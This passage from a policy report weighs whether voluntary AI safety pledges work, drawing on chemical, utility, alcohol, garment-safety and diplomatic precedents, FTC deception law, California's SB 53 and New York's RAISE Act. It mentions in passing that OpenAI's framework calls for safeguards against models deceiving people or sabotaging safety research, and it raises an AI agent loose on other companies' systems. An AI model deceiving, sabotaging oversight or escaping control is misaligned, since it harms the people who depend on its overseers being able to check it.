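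Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned in October 2026 over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. She told Biddle, in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), that she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people. She told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life.

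The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had left earlier that month, posted the clause he had signed in 2024. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that he had complained about it through a formal internal disclosure in September and that nothing changed. Nine days after he and Liguori went public, a Google executive told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also stopped including the lifetime restriction in new contracts.

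Two people who had already resigned won this concession within days, while 600 signatures had not changed the Pentagon deal. It helped that Google gave up very little, since British law already voids such a clause where it would stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure. But Google left existing contracts unchanged, so current staff have only its word that it won't use the clause. They want the contracts amended because they don't want to rely on Google's word, which is also why they want more than a web page about weapons.

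### Creators and AI training

Writers, musicians and artists outside the Hollywood contracts have had less success with voluntary arrangements on training data. In 2023 the British government brought copyright owners and AI developers together to write a voluntary code on copyright. By February 2024 the government had concluded that the two sides couldn't agree on one. Developers wanted access to creative work for training, while creators wanted control over its use and payment.

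In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators specify whether the company could train on their work, and said it aimed to have the tool in place by 2025. It had not released the tool when 2025 began. Meanwhile, in October 2024, more than 10,000 creators signed a statement that called unlicensed training a threat to their livelihoods. They objected to having to opt out at all.

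In July 2025 a coalition of European rights holders' associations criticised the EU's code of practice for failing to protect their members' work. xAI complained that the code's copyright chapter went too far in protecting such work.

Creators' main leverage is that they own their work. Big publishers have used it to sell licences, as News Corp did to OpenAI in 2024, and others have sued. A freelance illustrator has the same legal rights but can rarely afford to sue, and no developer needs her drawings in particular. Her only realistic options may be a public statement or a collective licence.

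### Who pays for the data centre's electricity?

Residents near data centres had no part in negotiating the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed at the White House on 4 March 2026. The companies committed to build, buy or fund enough new power for their data centres and to pay for the grid upgrades they need, without passing the cost on to other customers, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) presents this as a guarantee that data centres will not raise household costs.

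Trump presented the pledge partly as a way to improve the image of data centres, saying "They need some P.R. help", Inside Climate News reported. The power industry's main lobbying group welcomed the pledge, and NetChoice, a technology trade association, wrote that residents worried about energy use "have been answered". Lena Moffitt of the environmental group Evergreen Action objected in Newsday (2026) that ratepayers have no way to check whether the companies keep their promises.

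Residents do not seem reassured. Opposition to local data centres rose in Quinnipiac's polls after the signing. This doesn't prove the pledge failed, because many people may not have heard of it, and others object to data centres' noise or water use. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that by July a moratorium on data centres was winning mainstream support among House Democrats.

A household can't easily check this promise from its own bill. Suppose a data centre needs $100 million of new power lines and the local utility has 500,000 customers. If the utility spreads the cost evenly, each customer pays $200, probably over many years and mixed in with charges for fuel and storm repairs. A state utility regulator can see the accounts and set the rates, so it could turn the promise into a binding charge by requiring the data centre to cover the full amount. Residents can press for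 this at rate hearings, or ask local officials to refuse planning permission until the company agrees.

### Does bargaining power turn promises into contracts?

The groups differed in what they could withhold, and also in how secure their gains were.

| Group | What the other side risked losing | What the group obtained | Can the other side withdraw it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, 2018 | Scarce engineers and its reputation with them | A published promise on weapons | Yes, and Google did |
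| Google DeepMind staff, 2026 | Bad publicity, and labour if staff refuse work | Talks, and an assurance about the lifetime gag | Yes |
| Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | Little, as they threatened nothing | Public support from company leaders | Yes |
| Privacy groups and Access Now | The appearance of wide support | Freedom to campaign without endorsing the result | There is nothing to withdraw |
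| Hollywood writers and actors | Film and television production | Contract terms on AI | Not until the contract expires |
| Creators outside those contracts | Lawful access to their work | Licences for some large owners, little for individuals | Not while a licence lasts |
| Neighbours of data centres | Planning permission and favourable rates | A pledge they didn't negotiate | Yes, unless a regulator makes it binding |

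Bargaining power evidently helps, but Google's staff did not get a contract with it in 2018. They had enough power to end a military project, but they had no union to sign an agreement for them, and they accepted a policy that lasted less than seven years. The screenwriters could stop work and had a union that could put the result in writing. Unions also signed the binding agreement on factory safety in Bangladesh.

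Groups with little power of their own can do more than endorse or protest if they can persuade someone more powerful to act. Residents can appeal to regulators and planning boards, and creators can go to court. Campaigners who walk out of talks on a voluntary code are relying on legislators to take up the issue, so walking out is unlikely to work if no legislator is interested.

Bargaining also tends to protect the people who do it. Hollywood's contracts protect writers' pay and actors' likenesses, and a DeepMind union might win its members the right to refuse military work. People who could die in an epidemic that an AI model helped to cause have nothing to withhold from its developer. A union could probably come closest to bargaining on their behalf by negotiating protection for any employee who reports a skipped safety test. That protection would be a working condition for staff, and it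 would also give the public a better chance of learning that a test was skipped.

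## What became of unenforced pledges in other industries and in diplomacy?

Companies and governments made promises that nobody could enforce long before AI developers did, and researchers have since measured the results. American chemical companies that joined a voluntary safety programme cut their pollution no faster than companies that stayed out. Many English food and drink companies pledged to do what they were already doing. Clothing brands achieved more in Bangladesh, where unions could take them to arbitration. A declaration that 35 governments signed in Helsinki in 1975 had no legal force, yet it became useful to people whom some of those governments wanted to silence.

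| Pledge | Who checked | Penalty for a breach | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, American chemicals, from 1989 | The companies, then outside certifiers from 2005 | Expulsion, on paper | Members cut pollution no faster than non-members |
| Climate Challenge, American electricity, 1995–2000 | The government, from companies' own reports | None | No overall difference, but early joiners did better |
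| Responsibility Deal, England, from 2011 | Mostly the companies | None | Many weak or existing measures |
| Bangladesh agreement, from 2013 | Independent inspectors, who published their findings | Arbitration | Factories repaired most known hazards |
| The Alliance, Bangladesh, 2013–2018 | Inspectors working for the companies' own organization | Expulsion by other members | Factories repaired most known hazards, by its own count |
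| Kellogg-Briand Pact, 1928 | Nobody | None in the text | Conquest became rare after 1945, for disputed reasons |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Governments at review meetings, and dissidents unofficially | None | Dissidents used it against their own governments |

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In the 1980s a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and most of the American public didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

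Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. The codes told companies what to do but did not require specific results. The pollution code, for example, asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A member of the association's board described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but in the programme's first decade it never expelled anyone for this.

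In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined whether the programme worked anyway. They could do so because federal law required American factories to report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

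Adding up pounds of chemicals would have treated a mild solvent like arsenic, so the researchers weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was. They used the amount that a company could spill before it had to report an emergency:

weighted emissions = sum of (pounds of each chemical ÷ reporting limit for that chemical)

The limit is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones, so those two amounts count equally.

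King and Lenox then calculated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in that year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level. Say a plant emits 130 units when 100 would be normal, and a year later emits 120 when 90 would be normal. Its emissions have fallen by about 8%, but it hasn't improved relative to its peers.

By this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant in the simpler of two models but not in the second, which looked at changes within each company. The second model was a weak test because it relied on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox advise caution about claiming that the programme made its members worse, but are more confident that it didn't make them better.

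The programme also tended to attract companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business, perhaps because they had more need of a good reputation. King and Lenox acknowledge that members might have appeared to pollute more partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 non-members sped up their improvement while members improved at about the same rate as before. The industry's totals alone would therefore have suggested a much better result. A trade association can still give a flattering picture by leaving out the comparison. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but without figures for other companies, readers can't tell whether the programme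 contributed to the cut.

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. Economists who compared nearly 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated that membership made accidents less likely, though the size of the effect depended heavily on their method. This would make sense, because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while ordinary pollution mostly harms other people.

### What outside certification added

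The industry responded to King and Lenox that the programme had changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie, speaking for the industry, said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 every member had to be certified by an outside body. Critics of self-regulation usually ask for outside certification, and King and Lenox had hoped it would help.

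Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, a period that included years before and after certification was introduced. They compared members' emissions with those of other chemical plants, so that a fall across the whole industry would not be credited to certification. On average, they found no discernible effect of certification on emissions.

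Certification did not noticeably reduce accidents either. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same kind of comparison on 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant change in the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect.

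These results give reason to doubt that outside auditors would make the White House accord effective. A likely explanation is that the certifiers examined management systems, and a company can have the right procedures, committees and paperwork while emitting as much as before. An auditor who checks only whether an AI developer's controls are "operating as intended" could similarly approve a developer whose conduct hasn't changed.

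Researchers still disagree about voluntary pollution programmes in general. In an earlier version of the certification study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) noted that some economists considered such programmes quite effective, while others argued "with equal conviction" that they were useless or worse. Researchers would also lack the data to repeat these studies on AI. No law requires every developer to report its models' dangerous behaviour in a standard measure comparable to pounds of pollution per year, and there are too few frontier developers for this kind of statistical analysis.

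### Electricity companies that joined early and late

The Climate Challenge programme resembled the White House commitments of 2023 more closely, because companies made their promises to a government. In 1993 the Clinton administration was considering tradable permits to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Electricity companies were among the biggest emitters, and their trade associations offered a voluntary programme instead. The Department of Energy accepted the bargain, writing on its website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation".

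Each company chose its own target for 2000, reported its own emissions every year and could leave without penalty. The department reviewed the reports but could not punish anyone. By the end, companies had signed 124 agreements, and the signatories had produced about 60% of the industry's carbon emissions in 1990.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities. Of these, 62 signed at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. The companies that joined were different to begin with, so comparing emissions directly would have been misleading. Delmas and Montes-Sancho instead estimated how likely each utility was to join early, join late or stay out, given its size, political surroundings and past spending on pollution controls. They then tested whether those probabilities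 predicted the utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity.

Overall, participants did no better than non-participants. Early joiners had significantly lower emissions than companies that stayed out, but late joiners did not. But the size of the early joiners' advantage is hard to believe. In the researchers' example, a typical utility's emissions fall from 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000. They call this a relative decrease of 14.1%, but it is about 70% (14.1% looks like the yearly average over five years). Few utilities could rebuild their power stations that quickly. The calculation also uses the level of emissions in each year, so part of the gap may have existed before the programme started.

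Companies that joined early came from states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws more often. They spent more on dealing with regulators, were more visible and had already invested more in pollution controls. They therefore faced a greater threat from legislation and had less work left to do. Late joiners had invested less in pollution controls than even the companies that never joined.

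Late joiners also had reasons to sign without doing much. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had already committed to large cuts, so newcomers could expect the programme to look successful whatever they did. Staying out had also become embarrassing, and a non-profit listed one utility, Virginia Power, among the country's worst polluters partly because it hadn't joined. Such criticism can persuade a company to sign, but it gives the company no reason to change afterwards.

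The White House commitments of 2023 show a similar pattern. The first seven signatories scored better than the companies that joined in September, perhaps also because the early signers had less left to do. An early signature doesn't prove in either case that signing changed anything.

The utilities may still have achieved their political aim. Congress passed no limits on their carbon emissions during the programme, although it might not have passed any without the programme either. In simulations based on his experiments, Malhotra (2019) found that a shallow promise by a whole industry cut regulation supporters' chance of winning from 68% to 16%.

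### England's Responsibility Deal

In 2011 the British government invited companies, charities and public bodies to sign pledges on alcohol, food, exercise and health at work in England. *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* quotes the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, arguing that partners could make more progress "more quickly, with less cost than legislation". By July, 220 companies had joined and 110 had accepted the alcohol pledges, according to *Who has signed up*, a page from the drinks trade press.

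Six health organisations took part in the early discussions on alcohol but then refused to sign. They were the Royal College of Physicians, the British Medical Association, Alcohol Concern, the Institute of Alcohol Studies and two organisations that specialise in liver disease, according to the college's *Key health organisations do not sign responsibility deal*. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* explains that they objected to the drinks industry's conflict of interest, to weak measures that suited the industry and to the lack of any clear consequence for companies that broke their pledges.

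According to BBC News' *Health groups reject 'responsibility deal' on alcohol*, ministers had asked the health groups to sign so that industry, health bodies and government would present a united front. When the groups refused, the government replied that the deal was only one strand of its health policy and went ahead without them.

Industry then had even more influence over the deal. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, a later analysis of how it worked, found that major industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the main group in 2013. Alcohol companies and their trade associations held 11 of the 15 seats on the alcohol network, including the chair. Companies generally preferred pledges to inform consumers over pledges to change what they sold or how they sold it. Most of the pledges they chose were therefore unlikely to improve health much, even though stronger voluntary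 measures, such as limits on marketing, were available.

Some of the pledges were specific. One required that, by December 2013, over 80% of alcohol products on the shelf carry health labels showing the number of units, official drinking guidelines and a warning about pregnancy. Anyone could check this by visiting shops. But companies can meet a labelling target without reducing how much people drink.

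The other problem was that companies could sign up to things they were already doing. An employer that had offered its staff cheap bicycles since 2009, for example, could list the scheme in 2011 and report complete success. *Getting England to be more physically active* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2015) compared the exercise pledges with evidence on what works, and used signatories' published plans and progress reports to judge whether the deal had prompted each action. The researchers, at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, evaluated the food and alcohol pledges in a similar way. They generally found that most of the actions companies reported were already under way or would probably have happened anyway.

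This judgement was based on documents the companies had written, so it could have been wrong in particular cases. Some companies might also have started early because they knew the deal was coming. But the scores for the 2023 White House commitments don't show whether companies would have done what they pledged anyway, and a future evaluation of the accord could easily overlook this too, by giving companies credit for auditors they had already planned to hire.

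England later tried a voluntary target and a tax on the same ingredient. The government asked food companies to cut sugar by 20% between 2015 and 2020 in products such as biscuits, cereals and yoghurts. They cut it by about 3.5%. Over the same period, soft drink makers faced a new tax on sugary drinks and cut the average sugar content by nearly half. Companies can replace sugar with sweetener more easily in a drink than in a biscuit, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

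A drinks company loses sales if its customers drink less, so the most effective measures threaten its main business. Most AI safety work is less threatening to developers, since customers may well pay for a model that is harder to misuse. But a developer that promises to delay or abandon a profitable model is giving up revenue, much like a brewer that promises to sell less beer.

### Two answers to the Rana Plaza collapse

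On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed near Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh. More than 1,100 people died, most of them making clothes for foreign brands. Private auditors had inspected some of the factories inside, but not the building's structure. Western companies responded with two safety programmes. Both ran in Bangladesh for the same five years, but only one gave unions legal rights against the companies.

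The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a contract between clothing brands and trade unions. More than 200 brands eventually signed it, including H&M, Primark and Zara's owner, Inditex. Independent engineers inspected the brands' suppliers and published what they found. The brands had to make sure factories could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the Accord. If a brand broke the agreement, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the award.

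Walmart, Gap, Target and more than 20 other companies, mostly North American, refused to sign the Bangladesh agreement and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. They objected mainly because they feared open-ended liability in American courts, and Gap said it was ready to sign if the clause on disputes changed. The Alliance also inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that wouldn't make repairs. But unions were not parties to it, and its members had binding obligations only to one another, so neither workers in unsafe factories nor their unions could enforce them.

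Inspectors for the Bangladesh agreement found more than 80,000 hazards in their first round of about 1,100 factories. Common problems were missing fire doors, exits that could be locked and overloaded columns. Many factories missed their repair deadlines. The agreement's organizers reported that factories had fixed about 85% of those initial hazards by the time the original agreement expired in 2018.

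The unions used their right to arbitration twice, both times in 2016. They accused two brands of failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time and of failing to help make those repairs affordable. The tribunal in The Hague decided in 2017 that it could hear the claims, and both brands settled soon afterwards. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories. The proceedings kept both brands' names confidential. The unions brought cases against only two of more than 200 brands, but the others could see that the unions were willing to go to arbitration.

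The Alliance's figures looked even better. When it closed in December 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of the required repairs. It had trained well over a million workers in fire safety and set up a telephone line for reporting dangers anonymously. In its defence, it also pointed out that its members had made five-year financial commitments and that it had suspended many factories. This evidence suggests that a programme run by companies can achieve a lot without giving anyone else the right to sue.

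But the two percentages aren't comparable, because each programme decided what counted as a repair and when it was complete. Many factories supplied brands in both programmes, so campaigners could check one against the other. In 2016 four labour rights groups looked at 107 factories that the Alliance had described as on track. Using inspection reports from the Bangladesh agreement, they found that nearly half still had major structural problems. The Alliance disputed their findings. Still, an organization can report high compliance much more easily if it defines compliance itself.

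A randomized experiment provides better evidence that the Alliance achieved something. The economist Laura Boudreau ran it in 84 of the Alliance's factories, and the Alliance enforced a local law on worker safety committees in one group before the other. Enforcement made the committees more active and slightly improved safety. The experiment didn't compare the Alliance with the Bangladesh agreement, and no one assigned brands to the two programmes at random. The Alliance may also have worked harder because a stricter rival was operating in the same country and critics constantly compared the two.

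The Alliance closed after its five years, while brands and unions renewed their agreement several times and extended the model to Pakistan.

Clothing brands had an advantage over AI developers because they promised to police their suppliers and could threaten to take their orders elsewhere, while a frontier developer promises to police itself. Engineers also knew how to tell whether a column could support a building, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a model is safe. The contract itself would be easier to copy. A group of AI developers could join unions, insurers or large customers in signing a contract that names an inspector, requires publication and sends disputes to arbitration.

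### A treaty against war

The Kellogg-Briand Pact is probably the most ridiculed unenforced promise in diplomacy. Fifteen countries signed it in Paris on 27 August 1928, including the United States, France, Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan, and most other countries soon joined. They renounced war "as an instrument of national policy" and promised to settle disputes peacefully. The pact was a treaty, so it was legally binding, but it created no court, inspector or penalty. Governments also made clear that they could still fight in self-defence, and that each would judge for itself what counted as self-defence.

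Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany invaded Poland in 1939. For most historians that settled the matter.

Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, law professors at Yale, argued in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the pact nevertheless changed the world. Before 1928, they write, international law allowed a state to go to war over a wrong such as an unpaid debt and to keep the land it conquered, and it barred neutral countries from imposing sanctions on only the aggressor. Once war itself was illegal, lawyers and officials had to rethink these rules. In 1932 the United States refused to recognize Japan's gains in Manchuria, citing the pact. After the Second World War, prosecutors at Nuremberg relied on it to charge German leaders with waging aggressive war, and the United Nations Charter broadened the ban into a prohibition on the use of force.

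Hathaway and Shapiro also counted conquests. They calculated that an average state's chance of losing territory to conquest in any one year fell from 1.33% between 1816 and 1928 to 0.17% after 1948, or from about once in 75 years to once in almost 600. They credit 1928 rather than 1945 because, after the war, the victors mostly reversed conquests made since the pact and left older ones alone, though the Soviet Union kept much of what it had taken.

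Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, doubted that the pact explained the decline in wars of conquest after 1945. By then, nuclear weapons, American alliances and the memory of two world wars had given governments new reasons to avoid such wars. If these would have had the same effect without the pact, it deserves little credit. Another political scientist, Dan Altman, found that states rarely tried to conquer whole countries after 1945 but kept seizing small areas, often hoping the other side wouldn't fight to get them back. The norm against conquest may therefore be weaker than a count of large conquests suggests.

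The critics are probably right that the pact could not have done this alone. Hathaway and Shapiro make a good case for the narrower claim that people who later had the power to act found the text useful. Prosecutors at Nuremberg needed a rule that Germany had accepted before the war, and the pact gave them one. A company's promise could similarly help people investigating an AI disaster, but too late for the victims. The promise would also help less if nobody could tell what the company had done, and a skipped safety test is easier to hide than an invasion.

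### How dissidents used the Helsinki Final Act

The Helsinki Final Act had less legal force than the Kellogg-Briand Pact. The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every country in Europe signed it on 1 August 1975, after two years of negotiation. Albania was the only European state to refuse to take part. The signatories signalled that the Act wasn't legally binding by stating in the text that it isn't eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty.

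The Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and the Final Act declared them inviolable. In return, Western European governments insisted on a principle of respect for human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and on promises about matters such as reuniting families and access to information. According to the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, these passages alarmed some members of the Politburo. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reassured them that the Soviet government would remain master in its own house. The government expected to decide for itself what the promises meant, much as an AI developer decides what counts as a "robust" control.

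Many people in the West also thought their governments had made a real concession in return for empty promises. Neither side had planned for Soviet citizens reading the text. The Final Act required every signatory to publish it and make it widely known, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full.

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to monitor whether the Soviet Union was keeping its promises under the Helsinki Final Act. They collected accounts of political prisoners, persecuted believers and people the authorities wouldn't let emigrate, and sent their reports to the governments that had signed the act. Similar groups followed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In January 1977 more than 200 Czechoslovaks signed Charter 77, which called on their government to respect the Final Act and two United Nations human rights treaties.

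The political scientist Daniel Thomas traces what happened next in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001). A dissident who demanded free speech in 1974 was attacking the Soviet system, but two years later she could ask the government to do what its own leader had signed, which was harder to present as treason. Dissidents' reports also gave foreign politicians something specific to act on. Millicent Fenwick, an American congresswoman, met dissidents in Moscow and persuaded Congress to create a commission to monitor the Final Act. The signatories had agreed to hold review meetings, starting in Belgrade in 1977, so Soviet diplomats had to listen while other countries described the Soviet Union's failures to comply.

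Thomas argues that this pressure made repression more damaging to the governments that used it, helped independent movements survive and influenced reformers inside the communist parties, and so contributed to the peaceful end of communist rule in 1989. Others give much more weight to economic decline and to Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to use force to save allied governments. Thomas doesn't deny that these mattered. It is hard to say how long communist rule would have lasted without the Final Act, but the groups and their reports existed because of it.

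For most of its first decade, the Final Act did little to protect the people who relied on it. The police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp followed by five in internal exile. By September 1982 the authorities had imprisoned or exiled so many members of the Moscow group that the three remaining members shut it down.

The dissidents gave the text some force because they had information that the government wanted to hide, and could pass it to foreign governments with which Moscow wanted trade and arms agreements. The review meetings gave them a deadline for gathering it.

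A few unexpected groups have already invoked AI commitments that they weren't party to. British parliamentarians signed a letter, organized by campaigners, accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. AI company employees are closer to the position of the Helsinki dissidents, since they can see what outsiders can't and may suffer for reporting it. But they have no equivalent of the Belgrade meeting to prepare for. The White House accord provides for regular meetings among the companies but doesn't require them to let anyone else submit evidence or question a company that has fallen behind.

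## Can a voluntary promise be enforced after all?

People usually can't sue a company just for breaking a public pledge, because a pledge isn't a contract and the public gave nothing in exchange for it. But a company that makes a pledge is also telling people something about itself, and American law punishes companies that mislead their customers or investors. Since January 2026, California has also required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

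### When a broken promise becomes deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can apply it to voluntary promises as well as to advertisements. It has brought cases against dozens of companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two voluntary schemes for protecting Europeans' data.

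Under a policy statement that the FTC adopted in 1983, a company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

Suppose two developers each put a sentence about auditors on their sales pages in October, and neither has an auditor in January.

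| Element | "We will hire an external auditor by 31 December" | "We believe companies should hire external auditors" |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to mislead | Yes, if the company had no real plan to hire one, or left the sentence up after missing the date | Only if the company didn't believe it, or the rest of the page implied that it already had an auditor |
| Reasonable customer | Could easily rely on it, because it is specific | Should notice that the company has promised nothing |
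| Material | Probably for a hospital buying the model, less clearly for someone planning a holiday with it | Hard to show, because it tells a customer nothing about this developer |

Missing the date would not be deception in itself. If the first developer had signed a contract with an auditor who then withdrew, the developer was being honest when it wrote the sentence. The FTC would have a better case if emails from October showed that nobody had looked for an auditor.

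The second developer is safer but still at some risk, because the FTC considers the overall impression a statement gives. The White House accord's closing line is firmer than the rest, so the FTC could argue that customers would take the whole text as a promise. It would still have to show that the promise affected customers' decisions, which would be easier if a company had repeated it in its marketing.

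The penalty for a first offence is usually mild. The FTC generally can't fine a company for an ordinary breach of Section 5, but it can get an order against the company, and breaking that order can bring penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The order required regular outside assessments, and one assessor approved Facebook's privacy controls for a period in which the company already knew about the Cambridge Analytica leak.

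### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

On 30 September 2026, the day after the accord was signed, a senior FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation covers possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It had begun months earlier, so it was not a response to the accord. Keith (2026) noted in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

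In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A deception case needs both, since the FTC would have to compare what a company told customers with what it did. The agency also reportedly plans to question top executives and to send demands to other AI companies later.

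The subpoenas are the latest known step and are not accusations. The FTC decides whether to bring a case, because private citizens can't sue under Section 5. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the administration's Super Intelligence Force, and he may have to decide whether to act against companies whose accord the president has praised.

### California's SB 53

Under California's SB 53, the state no longer has to prove that a developer's promise misled anyone. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies in full to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

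Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The law mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as an incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage.

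| What the developer must provide | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Its safety framework | At all times, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Any material change to the framework, with reasons | Within 30 days | The public |
| A report on a new model, including summaries of its risk assessments | By the time it deploys the model | The public |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
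| A report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | The Office of Emergency Services |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

SB 53's deadline for reports on new models addresses cases like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released three weeks before publishing its safety report. But the law exempts a release whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could try to use this exemption for a public preview it calls "experimental", though the argument would be weak if millions of people were using the preview for ordinary work.

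A developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, or doesn't follow its own framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is, and only the state's attorney general can sue. That is tiny for a frontier developer. In the earlier example, delaying a model that had failed a safety test would cost $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.2% of the cost of keeping the promise. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, and a court might find several in one release. Even so, a developer would probably worry more about the publicity from a lawsuit and the internal documents it could reveal.

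SB 53 also lets developers revise their promises. Suppose a company loosens a rule on 1 March, releases a model under the new rule on 2 March and publishes the change on 30 March. It has met the 30-day deadline, but the public had no chance to object before the release. The text is unclear on whether the old version, the only one then public, still applied on 2 March. The law could have prevented this by requiring companies to publish a change before relying on it.

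### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had put in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework required special safeguards for such models, for example to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

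OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that it had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of its internal experts. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

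The Midas Project disputed both OpenAI's reading of the framework and its claim about the model's abilities. It pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous tasks. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the framework wasn't ambiguous.

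A developer shouldn't benefit from ambiguity in a document it wrote. When an insurance policy is unclear, courts usually interpret it against the insurer that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks. The law excuses a misleading statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. That exception doesn't cover breaking the framework, so an honest misreading might not protect OpenAI if a court preferred the Midas Project's interpretation.

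The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no court appears to have ruled on the dispute. The complaint showed that outsiders can use a published framework to make a specific accusation, but under SB 53 they have to persuade the attorney general to pursue it.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said it would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline could matter if an agent is still loose on other companies' systems, since those companies might otherwise wait up to 15 days for a warning.

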